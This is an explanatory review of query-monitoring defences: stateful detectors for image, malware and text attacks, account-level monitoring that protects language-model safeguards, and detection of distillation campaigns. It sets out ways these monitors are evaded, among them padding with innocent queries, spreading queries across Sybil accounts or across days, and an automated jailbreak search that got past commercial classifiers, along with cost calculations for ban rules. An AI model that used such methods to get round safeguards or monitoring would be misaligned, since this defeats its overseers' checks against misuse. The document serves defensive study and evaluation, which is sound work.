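Most of the adapted attacks finished in fewer than 10,000 queries, including those used to learn the threshold. On CIFAR-10, NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended model and about 1,500 against one that Blacklight protects. At $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, Blacklight adds less than a dollar to the cost of that attack. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. An attacker also has to tune the method once for each new kind of image, which took the researchers about 1,000 queries.

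These figures average only the successful runs, so they understate the cost of the harder attacks. HopSkipJump failed in half of its runs against Blacklight on ImageNet. If each failed run used its full budget of 100,000 queries, an adversarial image would cost about $190 on average, rather than the $41 average for successful runs. That might deter someone who needs thousands of images, but not someone who needs only one.

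Feng and colleagues left out zero-query attacks, which these detectors cannot catch. They also did not test other kinds of defence, such as distorting a model's confidence scores to mislead an attacker or trying to infer the attacker's goal. They expect their method to work against future detectors that leak information in the same way. The method gets less information if a detector hides its decisions or evaluates a whole series of queries instead of comparing each one with its nearest neighbours.

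## Detectors built since 2023 that look at how queries change

The attack that Feng and colleagues built in 2023 learns how far apart two queries must be to get past a detector, then keeps its queries that far apart. Several newer detectors combine evidence from many queries. Their designers reason that an attacker can disguise every pair of queries but must still make progress towards a goal, and that this progress leaves a pattern. In the designers' own tests, these detectors nearly always stop the 2023 attack, but a separate evaluation in 2026 found them much weaker.

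### A pattern that wider spacing doesn't hide

An attacker measuring a slope sends queries scattered around one point. Suppose a toy model takes four numbers as input, the point is (10, 10, 10, 10), and the attacker adds 6 to each number in turn. The table compares these queries with four unrelated ones from an honest customer.

| Sender | Queries, in order | Closest pair | Similarity of successive updates |
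|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | (16, 10, 10, 10), (10, 16, 10, 10), (10, 10, 16, 10), (10, 10, 10, 16) | 8.5 units | −0.50, −0.50 |
| Customer | (2, 3, 4, 3), (9, 12, 10, 4), (15, 18, 20, 9), (8, 4, 9, 7) | 8.7 units | 0.89, −0.91 |

A detector that compares each query only with the same sender's earlier ones, and refuses any within 8 units, would accept all eight. The last column tells the two senders apart. An *update* is the difference between one query and the next, so the attacker's first two updates are (−6, 6, 0, 0) and (0, −6, 6, 0). Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite:

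cos(δ₁, δ₂) = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ × ‖δ₂‖) = −36 / 72 = −0.5

If the attacker doubles the step from 6 to 12, the queries move twice as far apart but the cosine stays at −0.5. The customer's values jump about because the second picture is brighter than the first, the third is brighter still and the fourth is darker.

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call this cosine *delta similarity*. Real attacks add random noise to the whole image instead of changing one number at a time, but the result is nearly the same because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The values cluster at −0.5 for HopSkipJump and at about −0.71 for NES, because NES follows each random change with its exact opposite.

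Values for benign queries also average about −0.5, so neither a single value nor the average can reveal an attack. A detector has to examine the whole distribution, because an attack's values cluster at one or two points, while benign values on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.39.

### GWAD and the order of queries

Park and colleagues built a detector on this measure, called Gradient's Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD). It sorts the last 256 values into a 201-bin histogram, which a small neural network classifies as honest traffic or one of six attacks. For the honest traffic in training, the researchers used random numbers drawn from bell curves instead of real queries. The network trained on CIFAR-10 attacks also worked on ImageNet, and it detected each of the six attacks in at least 99.4% of checks.

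GWAD's false-positive rate, here the share of legitimate queries flagged, was zero on CIFAR-10 and on street scenes from a moving car, 0.03% on ImageNet, and 1.3% on infrared images taken from the air. It rose to 18% on faces cut from successive film frames. This was lower than Blacklight's 25% on the same frames, but GWAD would still be unusable for a customer with that kind of video.

GWAD's designers ran all the early tests against adaptive attackers. The 2023 method failed completely when combined with NES, HopSkipJump or QEBA, and succeeded in 5% of runs with Square. Varying the strength of the noise from query to query did not help the attacker either.

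Padding an attack with innocent queries can defeat GWAD. GWAD measures the change from each query to the next, so an innocent picture between two attack queries breaks the pattern. Detection stayed perfect with up to 1.5 innocent queries per attack query, but fell to about 80% with two and practically zero with ten. Sign-Opt, a hard-label attack, needs about 2,200 queries without padding. Adding ten innocent queries for each of these would raise the attack's cost from about $3 to $37, at $1.50 per thousand queries.

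Ordinary traffic could have the same effect. If a host fed all customers' queries into one stream, other people's pictures would fall between the attacker's queries without any effort from the attacker. A separate stream for each account would avoid this, but the attacker could then spread queries across Sybil accounts. The attacker would have to switch accounts often, since in one test a histogram of only 16 values was enough to catch HopSkipJump every time.

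Park and colleagues' remedy, GWAD+, reduces each picture to a 128-byte outline of its edges and compares it with the last 100 queries. Only pictures that resemble a recent one go on to the main detector. With ten innocent queries for each attack query, detection recovered to at least 99.2%. But GWAD+ brings back the comparison of pairs that GWAD was meant to avoid. If an attack query doesn't resemble a recent one, GWAD+ never examines how it changed. A busy service may also receive 100 queries in less than a second, although the researchers got similar results with a list of 1,000.

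### Query Provenance Analysis and lines of descent

Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), which Li, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, doesn't depend on an attacker's queries arriving one after another. It keeps a shared store and works out which earlier query each new one probably came from:

1. QPA makes a fingerprint of the query by PIHA's method and links the query to the most similar earlier one. It makes no link if the similarity is below a cut-off, which it sets using about 1,000 honest queries.
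2. The links join queries into groups. QPA gives each group a score, the sum of the similarities along its links.
3. Grubbs's test, a standard check for outliers, subtracts the average score from the highest one and divides by the standard deviation. If the result exceeds a critical value, QPA marks that group as suspicious and repeats the test on the rest.
4. A neural network that works on graphs examines the shape of any suspicious group with more than 15 queries. If the shape looks like an attack, QPA refuses the query.

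Wider spacing between queries helps an attacker less because step 2 sums the similarities. Spacing lowers each similarity, but the attacker still can't easily do without the queries. Suppose an attacker has sent 300 queries, each only 30% similar to its parent. The group's 299 links add up to about 90. An honest customer who sends five versions of one photograph, each 80% similar to the last, scores 3.2. An average would make the honest customer look more suspicious than the attacker.

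The shape of a group of queries matters because legitimate images sometimes form large groups too. An attack's queries spread out around one point, move forward and spread out again, forming a regular tree. QPA uses a neural network to recognise such trees. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.04% of legitimate queries across the main tests, and 5.3% in one set of tests without the network.

QPA wrongly flagged 0.23% of frames from 100 YouTube videos, compared with 32% for Blacklight. The Blacklight paper had reported 1.74% on a different set of YouTube frames, after removing exact duplicates. The false positive rate on video therefore depends heavily on the choice of frames.

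QPA's designers also ran the first adaptive tests. The 2023 attack method succeeded in 4% of runs on average, and never on ImageNet. In one traced run, NES stopped after 614 attempts because it found no spacing that worked. None of its queries was similar enough to an earlier one to trigger an alarm by itself.

The highest success rates were 20% for Square and 18% for QEBA, both on CIFAR-10. On some images these attacks finished within ten queries, before the group was large enough for QPA to examine. The neural network had also trained on examples of all six attacks in the test, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would detect an unfamiliar attack.

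QPA empties its store every 24 hours, so a patient attacker can spread an attack over many days. Li, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would take 333 days, by dividing an average of 6,721 queries by the 20 or so that an attacker can send before detection. The time varies widely by attack and dataset. By the same calculation, Square would need about 20 days on ImageNet, and SurFree only about four on CIFAR-10.

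### How the model's confidence moves

A fixed camera sends long runs of similar pictures, so detectors that check only for similarity raise many false alarms. The detector that Lee and colleagues described in June 2026 adds a second check, which uses soft labels to track the model's confidence. Small differences between ordinary frames should make the confidence vary at random. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift in one direction.

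Like Blacklight, the first phase compares segments of the image, but it rounds some values up at random to make the result harder to predict. Its threshold is lenient because it only has to collect runs of at least 15 similar queries. The second phase takes the label the model gave the first query in a run and tracks the model's confidence in that label through the rest. The host can do this even if customers receive only hard labels.

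A standard statistical check, the Ljung–Box test, then measures whether each score helps to predict later ones. It calculates

Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁² / (n − 1) + r₂² / (n − 2) + … + rₕ² / (n − h)]

where n is the number of scores, h is the largest gap considered, and rₖ is the correlation between scores k places apart. For 15 scores that fall by the same amount each time, r₁ is 0.8. If the test compares only neighbouring scores, Q is 11.7, and random wobbling would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand runs. If r₁ were 0.1, Q would be 0.18, which is quite ordinary. Lee and colleagues raise the alarm when chance would produce such a result less than 2.5% of the time.

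The tests included 300 honest runs of 50 queries, made up of unrelated photographs, noisy copies of one picture, and successive frames from camera feeds. The detector flagged none of these runs, while Blacklight flagged about two-thirds. Both flagged all 100 attack runs.

In another test, which mixed attacks with honest traffic, Lee and colleagues report an average false-positive rate of 6% on ImageNet, compared with 42% for Blacklight. They define the rate in that test as the share of flagged queries that were honest, so it is not comparable with the other rates in this section, which are the share of honest queries that were flagged.

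Legitimate video can also produce trends in a model's confidence. As a car approaches a road sign, the model may become steadily more confident about what the sign shows, and the Ljung–Box test would detect that trend as readily as one caused by an attacker.

There is little evidence that the new detector works against adaptive attackers. Lee and colleagues tested only the first phase, on 20 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 2023 method never succeeded against the new detector, but it never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 either, so only the ImageNet results show an improvement. The method had to add roughly twice as much noise to get past the new detector as it needed for Blacklight.

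Nobody in these tests tried to evade the second phase. For example, an attacker who needs a hundred samples around one point can send them in any order, so they could choose one that hides a trend.

### Malware and text

The detectors described so far are built for attacks that advance by small steps. Malware classifiers usually work with lists of features that a program either has or lacks, such as a call to a particular system function, so an attacker can't change a feature slightly. Attackers usually copy features from harmless programs into the malware without breaking it, and 100 queries or fewer are often enough to evade the classifier.

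Rashid and Such designed MalProtect for this setting. It compares each new query with up to 10,000 recent ones from all users, and also with the classifier's training data. Six indicators each produce a score:

- One measures how few features separate the query from its nearest neighbour in the store.
- Another counts how many features the query shares with a stored one.
- Two check for an unusually large number of features, one against the training data and one against recent queries.
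- The last two use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar kinds of program well, so a large error suggests an unusual one. MalProtect compares the error with the training data and with recent queries.

Using several indicators makes some forms of evasion harder. Suppose pairs of programs in the training data differ in 60 features and share 20, on average. An attacker's query that differs from an earlier one in 3 features scores (60 − 3) / 60 = 0.95 on the first indicator. If the attacker adds 50 useless features, the difference rises to 53 and the score falls to 0.12. But the attacker has to keep the features that make the malware work. If the two queries share 35 features, the score on the second indicator is still (35 − 20) / 20 = 0.75.

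A small model, trained on labelled examples of attacks and normal use, turns the six scores into a decision. If it detects an attack, MalProtect answers "malware", which the classifier might also have answered, so the attacker doesn't get the clear refusal that the 2023 method relied on.

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. Against an attacker who had the classifier's training data, MalProtect cut the attacker's average success rate from 84–94% to 5–13%. With versions of three earlier approaches, including PRADA and the detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner, the rate was 19–71%. Those versions had to omit parts that only make sense for images, such as the learned encoder. MalProtect misclassified harmless programs as malware at close to the same rate as the classifier alone.

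MalProtect's most influential indicator was the autoencoder's error compared with the training data. This indicator does not use earlier queries, so much of MalProtect's strength comes from checking inputs one at a time. Such stateless detectors have performed poorly against attackers who know about them.

Rashid and Such, who designed MalProtect, tested it on the Android programs against an attacker they also designed, which had full knowledge of the defence. This attacker changed fewer features at a time and removed some at every step to make its queries look more normal. This adaptation barely raised the attack's success rate, and in some cases lowered it. The researchers think the attacker was removing features that made the malware look harmless. If so, a better adaptation might succeed more often.

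*Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* (Maghsoudimehrabani, Azmoodeh and colleagues, 2022) proposed Stateful Query Analysis for text. This method looks for suspiciously similar sequences of queries that could lead to an adversarial text, and tries to stop the attack before it finishes. It slightly predates the other designs here, but like them it tries to detect the sequence of queries.

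Maghsoudimehrabani and colleagues report a detection rate of over 99.9% against several existing black-box attacks. That figure comes from the designers and covers attacks that already existed, a year before the 2023 method appeared. Two later results suggest caution. Blacklight also did well on text until Feng and colleagues adapted an attack to it. The 2023 method defeated IIoT-SDA, a malware detector that three of the five people who developed Stateful Query Analysis had worked on.

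### The Birmingham City University evaluation

In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Birmingham City University, tested GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, three detectors designed by other researchers. AdvQDet, from Wang and colleagues (2024), compares pairs of queries using an image encoder trained to recognise altered copies.

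The team first tested the 2023 method, combined with Square, on 200 ImageNet pictures. It failed on every picture against AdvQDet and succeeded on 4% against QPA, or 7% after four restarts. These results confirmed the designers' claims about that method.

Ali and colleagues then built their own attack, which surrounds the part of the picture it is working on with unrelated content that changes with each query, and restores the original surroundings at the end. In the table, "change allowed" is the largest change to any colour value in the finished image, as a share of the full range. A picture counts as a success if any run so far has fooled the model.

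| Detector | Attack | Change allowed | Success after one run | Success after further runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPA | Tailored | 5% | 34.5% | 54.5% after 5 |
| QPA | Tailored | raised to 9% | – | 87.5% after 15 |
| AdvQDet | Tailored | 5% | 21% | 39% after 10 |
| AdvQDet | Tailored | raised to 9% | – | 75.5% after 22 |
| GWAD | Ordinary Square | 5% | 99.5% | – |

QPA failed because it flagged too few queries. It flagged 92% of them under the 2023 method, but Ali and colleagues report that it flagged less than 4% in each run of the tailored attack. QPA must link queries together before it can recognise the shape of an attack, and it still links them by comparing pairs of images. Once the surroundings differ enough, it may have no tree of linked queries to examine.

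The repeated runs represent an attacker who waits for the host to empty its store. With QPA's daily reset, five runs would take five days, far fewer than the 333 its designers estimated. The results for larger changes are less worrying, because people are more likely to notice those changes.

GWAD failed against Square, an ordinary attack with no disguise. Its designers had trained it on six other attacks, and Square changes patches of the image instead of sampling random noise around a point. Park and colleagues had also counted an attack as successful only if the whole change, treated as a vector of pixel values, was less than 10% as long as the image's own vector. By that measure, most of the altered images in the table would not count, and Square's success rate falls to 1.1%. But when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1%, Square succeeded on 59% of images by either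 measure.

In these tests, the attacker received the model's confidence scores, so the results may not hold for a service that returns only labels. The researchers, like the detectors' designers, also had an interest in showing that their own method works.

The evaluation also measured AdvQDet's false alarms, which its designers had not reported. In a collection of skin photographs, 97% of those showing basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, set off an alarm because they resembled pictures of non-cancerous conditions. AdvQDet responds to a flagged query with the answer given for the most similar earlier picture, so a doctor who submitted a photograph of a cancer could get the answer for someone else's non-cancerous condition. Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining on such images might help.

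Combining the detectors with random cropping was more successful. The host crops each input at random and resizes it before the model classifies it. This cut attack success by up to 26.5%. Cropping makes the model's scores vary from one query to the next, so the attacker can't tell whether a small change in the score came from the latest alteration or from the crop. An attacker can average out that noise by repeating queries, but the repeats give the detector more to find. The host would also have to check how much accuracy its honest customers lose, since their pictures are cropped too.

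## Monitoring across requests to protect language-model safeguards

Near-identical queries are a less reliable warning sign with language models than with image models, because attackers and honest users alike can word the same request in very different ways. The attacker's goal is also different. It is usually a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards and produces help the company means to withhold. Companies check each interaction for jailbreaks individually, and some also look for patterns across many interactions.

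### Filtering one interaction at a time

A company trains its model to refuse harmful requests, then adds a separate classifier that checks the conversation, so an attacker has to fool both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two stages of checks for the model, which OpenAI released that September. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety compares the answer with a list of forbidden kinds of help and blocks it if it matches. For higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's internal activations while the model writes an answer. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the answer until a further check has finished.

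These filters also block some legitimate work. Anthropic sets the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to stop some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer a safety margin. The margin is larger than it was for earlier models. A wider margin lets fewer attacks through, but it also makes each flag weaker evidence that the customer meant harm, which becomes a problem when a company starts counting flags.

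### Perplexity, an early anomaly score for prompts

In 2023 researchers tried a much simpler filter, which is now mainly of historical interest. The automated attacks of the time added strings of gibberish to a harmful request, and gibberish is easy to measure. *Perplexity* is a score for how badly a language model predicts a text:

PPL = exp(−[log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ] / n)

Here n is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each p is the probability the model gave to a token after reading the ones before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 4.5. If the last token is unexpected and has a probability of 0.0001 instead, the perplexity rises to 32.

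*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. A second version scored the prompt in short windows, because a little gibberish may barely raise the perplexity of a long prompt. For example, if a prompt has 190 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1 in 10 each and 10 gibberish tokens with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, its perplexity is 16, not much higher than the 10 for the ordinary text alone. A window that covers only the gibberish has a perplexity of 100,000.

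It was difficult to generate attack strings that were both fluent and effective. When the researchers weighted an attack towards fluent text, nearly all its prompts passed the basic perplexity filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Weighting fluency any more heavily made the attack stop working. Even so, the researchers called perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed".

Perplexity measures how unusual the wording is, which has little to do with what the text means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives examples scored with GPT-2, an early language model. Changing "This film is good" to "This film is bad" reverses the meaning and raises the score from 137 to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. A filter strict enough to block every odd string would also block messages from people who type carelessly.

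Fluent attacks evade detection for the same reason. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter against hostile instructions planted in material that Google's model reads, such as a web page. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings, but poorly against one that wrote readable sentences. The paper also warned of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) described low perplexity as an advantage that attackers look for.

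Classifiers trained to recognise harmful content have since been used instead, because they can flag a fluent request for something dangerous. The newest designs add probes, small detectors that read the model's activations. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, combining probes with classifiers can greatly reduce the computation needed and lower the error rate. But these detectors are still stateless, so an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

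### The AI Security Institute's recommendation

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests AI companies' safeguards by trying to break them. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had got past classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, using only feedback on whether each input was flagged. People had earlier spent more than 3,700 hours trying to get past Anthropic's classifiers, with only one complete success.

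The search took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's system, and took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. These costs are too low to deter most attackers. Expertise is a bigger obstacle for now. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the Institute's help.

The resulting jailbreaks also worked on harmful questions that were not used in the search. An attacker would therefore need to run the long search only once, and could then send single requests from a new account. A monitor that looks for a long series of queries would have no more to detect than in a zero-query attack, so the company has to detect the search while it is running.

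Such a search is conspicuous because it triggers the classifier repeatedly. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the paper behind the announcement, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that companies should supplement their single-interaction filters with batch-level monitoring. They expect that this kind of attack would be difficult to stop by improving the classifier alone.

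The Institute ran the search on accounts that were exempt from bans. It says repeated flags on an ordinary account would probably lead to a ban, which it counts as an example of the monitoring it recommends. The search succeeded when nobody acted on the flags, but the results don't show how well a ban rule would stop it. The announcement does not give the number of flagged queries.

### How many accounts a search would use up

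A rough calculation shows how much depends on the ban rule. It rests on these assumptions, of which only the first and the price of an account come from published figures:

- The search takes 660,000 queries, as it did against Anthropic's system.
- The classifier flags half of them. Because the true share is unknown, the table also gives results for one in ten.
- The company bans an account after a fixed number of flags and doesn't connect it with the attacker's next account.
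- The attacker continues from each new account without losing progress, and pays $0.26 for it, the average American price of a phone verification in the Cambridge study.
- The classifier wrongly flags one honest request in a thousand.

| The company bans an account at its | Accounts used, half of queries flagged | Cost of those accounts | Accounts used, a tenth flagged | Average number of requests before an honest customer's ban |
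|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st flag | 330,000 | $85,800 | 66,000 | 1,000 |
| 10th flag | 33,000 | $8,580 | 6,600 | 10,000 |
| 100th flag | 3,300 | $858 | 660 | 100,000 |
| 1,000th flag | 330 | $86 | 66 | 1,000,000 |

A ban at the first flag would raise the attacker's costs about 260-fold, but it would also remove every busy customer. A ban at the hundredth flag would spare most individuals, but it would still remove a business that sends 100,000 requests a day and would add less than $900 to the attacker's costs. The company would do better to make accounts more expensive for attackers to obtain. It could check identities, since 3,300 verified identities would be much harder to obtain than 3,300 phone numbers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which illustrates how a developer might argue that its safeguards are adequate, includes both identity checks and bans.

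Measuring the share of an account's requests that the classifier flags would separate the two groups better. Under these assumptions, the share is 50% for the attacker and 0.1% for an honest customer. If the company banned accounts above 1%, the attacker could add harmless requests until its share fell below that level, but this would take 33 million requests in total and cost $16,500 at the price the Institute paid per query.

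The share of an account's requests that are flagged means little, though, until the account has sent enough of them. If the company waited for 100 requests before judging an account, the attacker could send 100 from each account and then abandon it. The search would need 6,600 accounts, which would cost about $1,700. A combined rule could ban new accounts after a few flags and judge older ones by their share of flagged requests, but it could wrongly ban a new user whose first project involved computer security.

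### What the companies do across requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both track behaviour by account. According to OpenAI's system card, accounts that reach defined risk thresholds get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human review. Reviewers look for repetition and escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits together. Anthropic may ban accounts for repeated violations, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. For businesses that connect their own software to its models, Anthropic bases warnings on thresholds for violations across the whole account.

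OpenAI can respond in several ways short of a ban. It may watch the account more closely, block a wider range of answers or ask the customer to apply for a programme for vetted users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the model refuses more cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, and that its monitors take in more context for these users. This approach suits cases where the evidence is weak, because a suspect account loses only some borderline help while the company gathers more information, and an honest customer can carry on with most tasks. In more serious cases, OpenAI may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones, according to The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a repost of a company statement.

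Counting flags cannot reveal a harmful purpose spread over harmless requests, so the companies also look at what the conversations have in common. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a tool that groups conversations by topic. It also describes hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then examines the summaries together for signs of trouble with the account. For example, summaries of a thousand similar political comments might reveal an influence operation that would be hard to see in a single comment.

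An OpenAI manager gave a smaller example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A defender could ask either question. Seeing both might help OpenAI recognise an attack, although plenty of defenders would ask both too.

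Some of this review happens long after the requests. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company found and disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. That could mean the safeguards work, or that monitoring missed the misuse.

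Both companies told the Institute that they had developed measures against its particular search, and both are still testing their defences with it. The Institute does not say what the measures are.

### What outsiders cannot check

The companies' descriptions omit most of what a reader would need to judge these systems. OpenAI's card gives no thresholds for its account reviews, and no figures for how many attackers the reviews catch, how many requests an attacker can send before being caught, or how often the reviews flag honest customers. It does report results for the monitor that checks individual conversations. OpenAI says the card is a public summary of an internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers.

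Some secrecy is reasonable, since the attack that Feng and colleagues built in 2023 worked by finding a detector's threshold. It did so using the detector's replies, though, without any published details. A company could disclose how many honest users' accounts it restricts without revealing the rule it uses.

It is also unclear how quickly monitoring would detect an attack. At an illustrative 1,800 requests a minute, a search of 660,000 queries would take about six hours, so a daily review could come too late. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals mainly with attempts to copy models, infers from public reports that existing batch-level defences probably detect attacks only after the fact. It also names the Institute's search as an attack that a working real-time version of these defences could stop. Late detection still lets the company repair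 the classifier, but the attacker may already have used the jailbreak.

The closest public tests cover single conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared monitors that read one message at a time with monitors that read the whole conversation so far. More context gives a monitor more chances to find a threat, but also more innocent remarks to mistake for one. Nobody has published a similar test across accounts, where a monitor would have far more text to misread.

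### Keeping the records

Monitoring across requests requires storing them, which conflicts with the *zero data retention* that the companies had promised some business customers. Under those terms, the company keeps neither the prompt nor the answer once it has processed a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often need this to meet their own duties of confidentiality.

Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models on June 9, 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires it to keep prompts and answers for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is a jailbreaking method that submits the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings until one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag,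 and each access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

That same month, OpenAI announced a different approach in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It acknowledged that its earlier safety systems for these customers judged each interaction alone. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on the customer's own servers. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert. OpenAI now lists the system in its developer documentation and reserves the right to make some models ineligible for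 zero retention.

Anthropic moved in the same direction in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of a rolling window of traffic, which customers can keep in their own cloud storage. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 with zero retention. Anthropic argues that analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not sufficient, so it has accepted for these customers a gap in monitoring it considers unsafe in general. The gap is less worrying because these customers are mostly large, identifiable companies.

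Anthropic's new system sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate. This works well if a thief has stolen the customer's login details, but badly if the customer is the attacker. Neither announcement explains whether the monitoring can compare records held by different customers, which it would need to do to detect one attacker behind several of them.

### Wrongful bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) provides rare data on large-scale enforcement. The table compares its figures for the first half of 2026 with those Anthropic published for the previous six months.

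| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in either period, so there were at least as many mistaken bans as overturned ones. If all the bans in early 2026 had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The figures also cover bans for every reason, including opening an account from an unsupported country, so they cannot give the false-positive rate of any one detector.

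Blocking an account by mistake can affect many people at once. Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, even when a member's account is in good standing. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send the requests of thousands of users through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole app. It still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", because valuable defensive work can look like an attack.

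*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) found that a monitor of pooled traffic flagged legitimate model testing as readily as copying, and it recommends human review before any enforcement. Human review is harder to arrange for customers with zero retention, because OpenAI's staff cannot read the requests that set off an alert. A customer who wants to contest a decision must decide whether to show staff the text that the system was designed to keep private.

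## Detecting distillation campaigns against commercial models in 2026

During 2026, American AI companies published figures on rivals' attempts to copy their models through the ordinary paid service. These disclosures are the fullest public record of query monitoring in commercial use. PRADA and the other early detectors of model copying examined one customer's queries at a time, but these rivals spread their requests over thousands of accounts.

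Companies routinely use distillation to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. Anthropic objects that rivals who do this get advanced abilities for a fraction of the development cost, then release the copies without comparable safeguards.

### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table gives its findings for each laboratory. *Metadata* here means information that accompanies a request, such as its time and network address.

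| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities it wanted to copy | What tied the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using software tools, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
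| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, using software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic recognised copying from the requests themselves, which came in huge numbers, repeated the same structures and concentrated on a few abilities that are valuable for training. It relied on metadata to identify the laboratories responsible, and in some cases on other companies that had seen the same behaviour. A host can ban accounts based on the request patterns alone, without knowing which laboratory is behind them.

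DeepSeek sent less than 1% of the exchanges, so a search for high volume could easily have missed it. Its accounts stood out because they shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

Anthropic described four responses. It built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to detect copying, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, and tools to find accounts that act together. It shared technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. It tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. It was developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a copy without making them worse for customers.

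### Why a limit on each account would miss the copying

In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of sending about 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 accounts. OpenAI later reported a campaign against its own models, and the table includes the two busiest days of that campaign.

| Campaign | Queries | Accounts or users | Average for each |
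|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, Anthropic | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot's share of these | over 3.4 million | "hundreds" | at least 3,400 |
| Alibaba affiliates, Anthropic | about 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | about 1,150 |
| July 24 and 25, OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

If the accounts in the two Anthropic cases were active for 30 days, each sent an average of about 22 queries a day in one case and 38 in the other. A programmer whose coding assistant makes several requests for each task could easily send more. A daily limit low enough to stop the copiers would therefore stop many ordinary customers first.

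A lifetime limit would do little better. If Anthropic had allowed each account only 300 queries, the three laboratories would have needed about 53,000 accounts instead of 24,000. At $0.26 per phone verification, the extra accounts would have cost about $7,600.

Some accounts were used much more than average. Moonshot had fewer than a thousand accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, which leaves an average below 600 for the other two laboratories' accounts. But even 3,400 exchanges in a month is only 113 a day, and Anthropic found Moonshot's campaign hard to recognise as a single operation because it used several types of account.

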